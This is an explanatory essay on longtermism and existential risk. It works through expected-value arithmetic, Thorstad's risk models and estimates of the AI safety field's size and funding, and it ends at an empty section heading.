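# Longtermism, Existential Risk and the Charge of Self-Importance

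## What do longtermists claim, and what are they accused of?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority. Its defenders are concerned with the next thousands or even millions of years. The view grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Many longtermists conclude that preventing human extinction is among the most important work there is. Much of the public argument has been about the researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

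Critics dispute longtermism's premises, as they would those of any moral theory, but much of the hostility is more personal. Longtermists hold that a small number of researchers and donors may be doing work that matters more than nearly everything else, and the people who reach this conclusion tend to be those researchers and donors themselves.

### The premises

In *Longtermism*, the Centre for Effective Altruism bases the view on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is.

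The case for counting future people often starts with an example from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in a forest, and a child later cuts her foot on it. It seems to make no moral difference whether this happens in five years or five hundred. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states the general principle that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. This conflicts with the common practice in economics of valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a life saved a thousand years from now would count for about one three-millionth of a life saved today. The principle still allows for special ties. A parent may rescue her own child before two strangers, and someone may owe more to her neighbours than to people in the year 3000.

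*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares the 5,000 years of recorded history with how long humanity might still last. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has over 200,000 years left. The Earth may stay habitable for humans for another billion years. Even over the shorter span, if the population stays near present levels, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. The total would be far larger if people settle other planets or if conscious minds can run on computers. This is a claim about how much could be lost if humanity does not last, not a prediction that it will.

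The premise about influence is harder to defend, because most of what anyone does today leaves no foreseeable trace after a century or two. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this worry as the "washing-out hypothesis", the idea that the expected difference between two actions may shrink so fast with time that near-term effects usually matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, but argue that others can influence which "persistent state" the world enters, meaning a condition in which it will probably remain for an extremely long time. If one such state is much better than another, and the world has not yet settled into either, then an action that shifts the odds between them has an effect that will not fade, because the state itself lasts.

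Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent, and a species that survives its dangerous periods might last a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill also describe an authoritarian government that uses superintelligent AI to put down every rival, then hands power to a machine with the government's ideology built in. People would still exist in that future, but those alive today would have lost the chance to improve it.

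### From longtermism to strong longtermism

Longtermism follows almost directly from these premises. If people count whenever they live, if there may be a great many of them, and if what we do now can affect them, then trying to help them deserves serious effort. How much effort it deserves, compared with treating malaria or improving schools, is so far an open question.

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who gave longtermism its name, informally distinguishes longtermism, which holds that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, from strong longtermism, which holds that it is *the* key moral priority. When he proposed the word in October 2017, he defined it in the strong sense. He later used "longtermism" for the weaker claim,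 which he expected most people to find attractive, and kept "strong longtermism" for the view that even its proponents regard as unintuitive. He pointed out that environmentalists, similarly, claim that protecting the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing. In older texts, an attack on "longtermism" may therefore be an attack on the strong view alone.

Greaves and MacAskill define the strong view more precisely. By "the far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from the moment of decision. Their thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money when free to support any cause, and which career a person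 should choose, so the thesis could be true even if the far future had no bearing on whether to keep a promise to a friend. They think the good a donor can do in the far future is many times larger than the good available this century, not that the latter is small. They argue separately for a claim about value (which option is best) and a claim about duty (which option one ought to choose).

What carries the argument from "many people, slight influence" to "most important" is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a donor has $4 million. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, on the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use, so the money would save about 1,000 people. Suppose that the same sum could instead buy a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise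 kill 5 million. The expected value of the second option is

1/1,000 × 5,000,000 + 999/1,000 × 0 = 5,000 lives.

By this measure the long shot is five times better than the bednets, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the 5 million is replaced by everyone who might ever live, the probability can shrink enormously before the product drops below 1,000. Pessimism about humanity's prospects changes the result less than one might think. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. Philosophers on both sides of the longtermism debate take seriously the separate dispute over whether a reasonable person should keep obeying the calculation when the probabilities become minute.

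### Existential risk

Longtermists worry most about existential risks. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a threat of either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or drastic and irreversible damage to its chances of developing well in the future.

The definition includes the word "premature" because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the subject, writes of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because he does not think it would have to be a catastrophe if our descendants became a different species. He also treats extinction as only one of four classes of existential catastrophe. In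 the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he describes as something close to the greatest feasible command over nature; reaches it in a form that is dismally and irreparably flawed; or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. Many people could live through these other catastrophes, so a permanent worldwide tyranny might well qualify.

Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but conceded that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement.

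Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. Someone who expects a real chance of catastrophe within her own lifetime has reason to prevent it for the sake of people already alive. A longtermist may care less about survival than about the values or political institutions that survivors will inherit. The child in the forest also differs from the people whom extinction would prevent, because she will exist whether or not she gets hurt, while the existence of far-future people, who may live centuries or more from now, depends on what happens before then. Their absence is a vast loss only if it is good for additional worthwhile lives to come about, and not everyone who accepts the lesson of the broken glass accepts that.

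### Where the view came from

Concern for distant descendants is old. The oral constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy required decision-makers to consider future generations as well as the present one. The modern philosophical argument owes most to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed most people would think the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far might be a tiny fraction of its whole history. If nobody survived, the rest of that history would be lost.

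In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians, who hold that one should bring about the greatest total well-being, should prioritise reducing existential risk over settling space sooner. An advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of happy lives around other stars, so every year of delay loses some of those potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades, so the chance that humanity never settles space matters far more. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians could shorten their principle to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

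In November 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where a small staff worked on extinction, forecasting and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. For years it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toby Ord, a researcher at the institute, had founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, so some of the same people were studying human extinction and comparing charities. Ord and MacAskill settled on the name "longtermism" around 2017. Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which made the case to general readers, in 2022. PhilPapers, an online bibliography of philosophy, lists MacAskill's book and Greaves and MacAskill's paper as the canonical defences.

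The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after what its staff described as growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy. Academic work on the subject has continued. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) runs to some 600 pages and includes both supporters and critics, from philosophy, economics, law, psychology and other fields.

### Three accusations

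Longtermists give practical advice. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney mention philanthropists who could fund more work to reduce existential risks, talented people who could devote their careers to it, and policymakers who could give it more public money. Critics' accusations concern who takes this advice and what it gives those people reason to think of themselves.

The concentration objection is about what the argument implies. If even a slight reduction in existential risk is worth more in expectation than any ordinary good, then the few people able to bring one about are doing work so valuable that nursing, teaching and famine relief count for almost nothing by comparison. Critics take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. *against longtermism*, a blog essay about an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, complains that strong longtermists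 would have us ignore what our actions do over the next 100 to 1,000 years. This overstates the thesis, which is only comparative, but the objection does not depend on the overstatement, because a large benefit can still count for very little beside one many times larger.

Critics who make the flattery charge question why people believe the argument. Longtermists who work on existential risk can see themselves as among the most consequential people alive, at a moment that Parfit called the hinge of history. A critic may suspect that the appeal of this role explains their conviction better than the quality of the reasoning does. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unreliable because of what caused people to hold it. A critic can make it without finding any error in the premises or the multiplication.

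Other critics compare the longtermist movement to a religion, rather than criticising its argument or the psychology of individual believers. The best known is Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist community and now writes against it. These critics see a community that expects either catastrophe or something like paradise, thinks the outcome may depend on its own efforts, and expects members to give a great deal of money and time. Historians call one part of this pattern millennialism, the expectation that the world will soon be totally transformed, for good or ill. Moral philosophy cannot settle whether the word fits, because that depends on how longtermists live, organise and talk about the future.

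Any of these accusations could succeed while the others fail. If everyone who accepted strong longtermism did so with dread and would have much preferred an ordinary life, the flattery charge would fail, but the view would still imply that the same few people's work outweighs nearly everything else, which would seem just as absurd to critics. If psychologists showed that vanity was the main reason people become longtermists, outsiders would have grounds to put less trust in the believers' confidence and to check the arguments again, but the number of people who may live in the future would not change. The comparison with religion is independent of both charges. A reader who accepted every line of Greaves and MacAskill's paper but never met another longtermist would still face the concentration objection, and a group with every habit of a sect might still be right about the chance of extinction.

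## How does the arithmetic make a few people's work so important?

Suppose that 1,000 people spend their careers trying to prevent human extinction, and that together they lower the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose too that if humanity survives, 10¹⁶ people will live in the future (a 1 followed by 16 zeros, or ten thousand trillion). In expectation the field's work is then worth

0.001 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ lives,

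or 10¹⁰ lives, ten billion, for each of the 1,000 people.

Someone who gives $10,000 a year to charity for 40 years gives $400,000 in all. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bednets could save a life, and the philosopher David Thorstad uses this figure as his benchmark in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). At that price, the donor saves about 80 people. Few of us will ever do that much good, but on these assumptions each researcher does 125 million times as much.

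If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the same cut in risk would save 8 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 for each researcher, which is a hundred times the donor's total. The increase from a hundred times to 125 million times comes entirely from counting people who do not yet exist, so the comparison depends heavily on how many of them there will be.

### Counting future people

The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He imagined one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He called this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸).

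With computer minds included, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Even so, he said, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but the product of his own numbers is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The difference hardly matters to the argument, since either number would far exceed any ordinary good.

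Ten years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each able to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. This gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time, or 10³⁸ century-long lives for each century the supercluster is full. He converted this to "about 10²⁹" lives a second, and later in the paper to "more than 10²⁹". A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the correct figure is about 3 × 10²⁸, roughly a third of what he wrote. His figure for biological humans is correct, since ten billion people around each star makes 10²³ people, or 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, and he claimed only "over 10¹³". His exchange rate between risk and delay is also correct, since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

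Bostrom's numbers are mostly estimates of how many people there would be room for. Greaves and MacAskill need expected numbers, which also account for the chance that those people never exist. Their working paper of June 2021 uses three. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, which they think any reasonable person should regard as a minimum. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that humans fill the solar system and no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that ten billion people live in each century for a million years, all of them on Earth. Elliott Thornley's official *Summary* of the paper instead derives 10¹⁴ from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years at the same population. The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report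 that a 2023 draft keeps 10¹⁴ and gives a range of 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ for larger futures.

The main estimate is so high because the largest scenario dominates the average. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself, so the probabilities a person assigns to smaller futures make little difference.

Greaves and MacAskill then ask how many lives society would save, in expectation, by spending $100 on reducing various risks. They put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $4,000, so $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives.

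| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger healthcare systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The arithmetic in each row is correct, allowing for rounding. Every row beats bednets on the two larger estimates. On the smallest, healthcare does slightly worse than bednets and the search for remaining asteroids does far worse. Of the options that could still be funded, only AI safety beats bednets on that estimate, by a factor of 4,000. It also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They instead judge that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction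 in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

Those judgements suggest how generous the example of the 1,000 researchers is. If each costs $100,000 a year for 40 years, the field costs $4 billion. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, that would lower the risk by 0.004 percentage points rather than 0.1, and each researcher would be worth 400 million lives instead of ten billion. Even at this rate, which Greaves and MacAskill intend as a cautious minimum, a researcher would be worth five million times as many lives as the donor.

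### Thorstad's model

When we multiply 0.001 by 10¹⁶, we assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will have its whole future. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges this assumption. Many people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable also think the risk is very high. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction. If every later century is about as dangerous, humanity will almost certainly die out long before it has had 10¹⁶ descendants, whatever anyone does now.

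Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, needs only two quantities. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20 per cent this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life.

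Suppose that people now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, v, plus the value of everything afterwards, which is v(1 − r)/r again. Those two add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain doesn't depend on the level of risk, r. If r is high, cutting it by a tenth removes more danger, but the future that follows is shorter in the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether would gain only v, the value of a single century.

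If v is ten billion lives and r is 20 per cent, lowering the risk from 20 to 19.9 per cent cuts it by a fraction of 0.005. The gain is 0.005 × 10¹⁰, or 50 million lives, so the share of each of the 1,000 researchers falls from ten billion lives to 50,000. It falls so far because 10¹⁶ lives would take a million centuries at ten billion lives a century, whereas in this model surviving the present century is worth about five centuries of lives.

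Fifty thousand is still 625 times the donor's 80, so the model alone does not reduce the researchers' work to the importance of an ordinary good cause. But whether they save more people than the donor now depends on how effective they are. If they achieved only a thousandth of the reduction in the example, each would save 50 people in expectation, fewer than the donor. If survivors were guaranteed 10¹⁶ future lives, each researcher would still save ten million with the same small reduction.

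In the model, the same reduction in risk is also worth more when the danger is smaller, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Lowering risk by 0.1 points is worth a hundred times more if the risk in each century is 0.2 per cent than if it is 20 per cent, because the safer world has a longer future to protect. Thorstad tries several changes to the assumptions that might help the pessimist. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, each researcher's figure rises to 250,000. If value grows with the square of time, it rises to 2.25 million. If the researchers could somehow cut the risk in every future century by the same fraction, and value did not grow, the figure would again be about 250,000. These increases are substantial, but the results are still far below ten billion.

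In *Three mistakes*, which became the article *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds because it is a change in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of about 1.8 in a million each century (Thorstad incorrectly gives 1.6). Someone who puts the present risk at 20 per cent must therefore assume that it falls about a hundred-thousandfold and stays there. People today may be able to affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but it is hard to see how they could do this for ten million centuries.

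Thorstad also criticises estimates that treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work Greaves and MacAskill used for their pandemic figures, assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. On one of their models, each year of future life saved would cost $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for bednets. But people saved from a pandemic may still die out from another cause. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. With that assumption and a total risk of just 1 per cent a century, the cost was still $1,800 to $5,000.

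Finally, he objects that longtermists often assume that the population will hold steady or grow, whereas standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. With one billion lives per century instead of ten billion, the 50,000 becomes 5,000.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to restore the large numbers is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

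Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and that afterwards risk falls to a much lower level. Let S be the value of the future from that point. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first part can never exceed the fv of the simple model. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth, and it can be enormous. For the 1,000 researchers, with risk at 20 per cent during the dangerous period, the expected lives for each person are:

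| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.4 million | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 million | 13 million | 52,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8 billion | 1.3 billion | 230,000 |

To get back to something like the original ten billion, the danger must pass quickly and later risk must fall to about one in a million per century. (Thorstad's own text slips here. He writes that a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth 160 centuries of life if two dangerous centuries give way to a risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and his table give 16. The 160 belongs to 0.01 per cent.)

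The length of the dangerous period matters because each additional century brings another risk of catastrophe. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year is out, and would do better to enjoy the time he has left.

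Longtermists do not dispute this part of the reasoning. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) writes that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, there is no longer a good case that reducing it is enormously valuable. He adds that people must be able to do something about the danger while it lasts. The dispute is over whether there is good reason to expect safety later.

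Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad answers that they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk, or by how much. He takes greater international unity as an example. A world government would answer to everyone, so it would care more about a threat to everyone than a single country does. But India and China each contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, so the importance of survival to their governments would rise less than sevenfold. Even for a country with 5 per cent, it would rise only twentyfold. Risk has to fall 200-fold to go from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and 200,000-fold to reach one in a million.

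In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, additional consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his economic model, risk may rise for some time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several doubts. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, and the same pessimists complain that societies have never done this.

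Parfit thought that humanity would be less vulnerable once it had spread to other planets. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under a single agent able to manage every risk. Thorstad leaves AI out of *High risk, low reward* because it is too large a subject for one paper. This is a considerable omission, since many of the people in dispute work on AI.

A blog essay, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies more simply that the expected value of the future stays small only if a person is almost certain that risk will never fall to nearly zero. Its example is someone who is 99 per cent confident that risk will stay at 20 per cent for good, but gives a 1 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a one-in-a-million risk. Her estimate for each researcher is about 80 million lives rather than 50,000, and nearly all of it comes from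 the possibility she thinks unlikely. She would have to give that possibility odds of less than one in 160,000 for it to add less than 50,000 lives. Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to expect a safe future, but I doubt that they justify odds that low.

The reply has a drawback. The more the case relies on small chances of very large futures, the more it depends on a separate, disputed claim that tiny probabilities should govern what people do.

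### The work and the worker

These calculations count every life equally, including the researcher's, and compare actions by how much they are likely to achieve. MacAskill treats influence as a feature of a person's position. A farmer in a rural part of the Central African Republic may live at a decisive time but have no opportunity to affect it, and this doesn't make the farmer any less worthy. A person also doesn't have to achieve anything to be influential. Under MacAskill's definition, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they chose not to.

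The distinction helps answer critics who think longtermists consider themselves better than other people, but the unequal importance of the work still has practical consequences. If a hospital has one bed and two patients, and one of them is among the 1,000 researchers, the arithmetic gives the hospital an overwhelming reason to treat her. Many countries accepted a mild version of this reasoning when they vaccinated health workers early against COVID-19. The longtermist version is much stronger because it puts ten billion lives on one side of the comparison. A longtermist can reply that patients have equal claims to treatment whatever their jobs, but she is then limiting what people may do for the sake of expected value, and that limit doesn't come from the arithmetic.

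The ten billion itself is more open to objection, because it is an average, the field's total divided by 1,000. A person deciding whether to join needs to know her marginal contribution, which is how much her joining would change the total. The first people in a field usually take the best opportunities, so later arrivals add less. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid figures show how large the difference can be. On their main estimate, the completed survey saved 500 million lives for every $100, while finding the remaining large asteroids would save 300,000 for the same amount, about 1/1,700 as many. If the researchers' total effect grew with the logarithm of their number, a common way to model diminishing returns, the next person to join would add about a seventh of the average, or 1.4 billion lives.

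She may also be replaceable. If the next applicant would have done the job 95 per cent as well, then by taking it she adds only the remaining 5 per cent, plus whatever good the other applicant does elsewhere. Ignoring the good done elsewhere, her contribution falls to about 70 million lives. The same two corrections reduce Thorstad's 50,000 to about 360, and the 8,000 that counts only people alive now to about 58, which is less than the donor's 80. Ordinary facts about hiring can therefore decide whether she or the donor saves more lives when the stakes are merely large, but they barely affect the comparison when the stakes are astronomical.

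Diminishing returns also mean that the concentration is partly temporary. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument depends crucially on these problems being neglected, and that they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney use "minimal" longtermism for the view that the case holds only for limited further spending, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive version is right. If only the minimal version is true, a few people's work matters so much partly because not many others are doing it.

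The researchers also rely on everyone else. Without farmers they would starve, and without nurses, teachers and officials there would be no field for them to work in. If all the farmers stopped work, all 10¹³ lives would be lost, so by that test farmers as a group deserve credit for all of them. But the nurses and the researchers do too, so the credits add up to several times the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. If the researchers are one party and everyone else is the other, and neither can lower the risk alone, each party gets half. Each researcher then gets credit for five billion lives, and each of the other 8 billion people gets credit for 625, more than the donor saves with bednets. This seems a fairer way to share praise, but it does not tell anyone which job to take. One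 more farmer changes the food supply very little, because there are already so many.

Some ordinary work may reduce existential risk directly. The pandemic estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's paper concerns spending on healthcare systems rather than specialist researchers. With 10¹⁶ future lives, $100 of this spending saves nearly two lives in expectation, about 70 times their estimate for the same amount spent on bednets. Their bednet estimate deliberately leaves out long-run effects. They think it possible but unlikely that bednets are the best way of helping the far future. If the donor's $400,000 lowered extinction risk by one part in 10¹⁴, perhaps because healthier countries cope better with disasters, it would save another 100 lives in expectation, more than the 80 it saves directly. The donation might equally raise the risk by that much.

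If we count the long-run effects of other careers as well as those of the research, the number of future people multiplies both and cancels out of the comparison. Each researcher in the example lowers the risk by one in a million. How far that outweighs a career in nursing, farming or government depends on how much those careers change humanity's chances of survival, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

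## How small is the group, and who gave it the task?

The earlier arithmetic used a hypothetical 1,000 researchers, which is probably close to the real number. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 1,100 people were working on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on it count as one. About 600 did technical research, such as testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the other 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

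### What the count includes

McAleese found 70 technical organisations and 45 others, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He overcounted some groups and missed others. Apart Research appears twice in his technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. He listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another commenter objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, so he had missed research institutes in China and academics who do the same work under another name. This commenter expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the number who work on AI safety.

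The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simple definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and notes that it fits poorly with how people in the field often talk. By that definition, an engineer who removes racial bias from a hiring program works on AI safety even if she has never thought about extinction. McAleese's list includes some groups best known for work on present-day harms, such as the AI Now Institute. The list leaves out everyone who studies engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so it is not a count of existential risk researchers.

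About one in eight of the people McAleese counted work for three public bodies. The British government's AI Security Institute, the largest employer on the list, has 75 people, the European AI Office has 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Elected governments can change these bodies' instructions or close them. Another tenth of the people counted work for four AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta). Most of the rest work for charities, universities and small firms, and no elected official chose their task.

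### Donors and members

A few rich people have paid for much of this work. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) lists some of the main funders. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks more generally. These grants total $332 million, though some of the AI money went to work unrelated to existential risk. The foundation gave the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million and spent $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million. Open Philanthropy was clearly a major funder, but the paper gives no total for the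 field, so its figures do not show what share of the money came from any one donor.

Relying on so few donors is risky for the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund in 2022. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt later that year. The next large donors may come from the AI companies. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, July 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, many of them about to become extremely rich, were exploring philanthropy. Their donations would make the field less dependent on one foundation, but these donors would have a financial interest in the companies whose products the field studies.

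Cremer and Kemp describe the people in the field as unrepresentative of humanity and, to varying degrees, similar to one another in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender and nationality. As partial evidence, they note that the main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly at elite universities. The only survey they cite for sex and age is of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Of 760 members who responded in 2007, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. But few of them studied existential risk for a living, so the survey is weak evidence about the people who do. Cremer and Kemp's description is better read as testimony from two people who knew the field well.

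Some of it may also be out of date. In 2021 they wrote that analytic moral philosophers dominated the highest levels of existential risk research. But more than half of the people in McAleese's 2025 count do technical work on AI, and his list includes a research group at Peking University and an institute in Beijing.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

When they wrote the paper, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Both thought the subject vital. They criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

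Cremer and Kemp argue that this approach builds a disputed moral theory into what looks like a science of risk. Bostrom counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered one, as would people wiped out by a nuclear war. Someone who cares most about equality or virtue may see nothing terrible in the first future. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could kill everyone from the debate about which futures are worth having.

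Cremer and Kemp also criticise how the field assesses danger. Climate scientists treat risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the effects of their response. Writers on existential risk more often take a list of hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Their example of what this misses is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The scheme may look fairly safe on its own, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, when societies were least able to cope.

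Cremer and Kemp also object that the field treats technology as almost impossible to stop. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk this century, but in *The Precipice* he recommended research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or halting it. Cremer and Kemp argue that governments have held back technologies before, citing a 1976 treaty that appears to have curtailed military research into changing the weather.

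It is harder to establish how many people hold the combination of views they attack. They call it an ideal type, meaning a simplified model that individual writers match only in part. As evidence of its influence, they report that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations together by May 2021, whereas a paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. These counts show whose definitions people used, but a researcher can cite Bostrom's definition and reject his view of the ideal future. The criticism applies more directly to Bostrom than to an engineer who works on AI safety because she fears for her own children.

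Cremer and Kemp say that an unusual moral view may still be correct. Only 23.6 per cent of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. They argue that when moral theories are so uncertain, it is dangerous for one of them to shape decisions that affect everybody.

### How a community forms its beliefs

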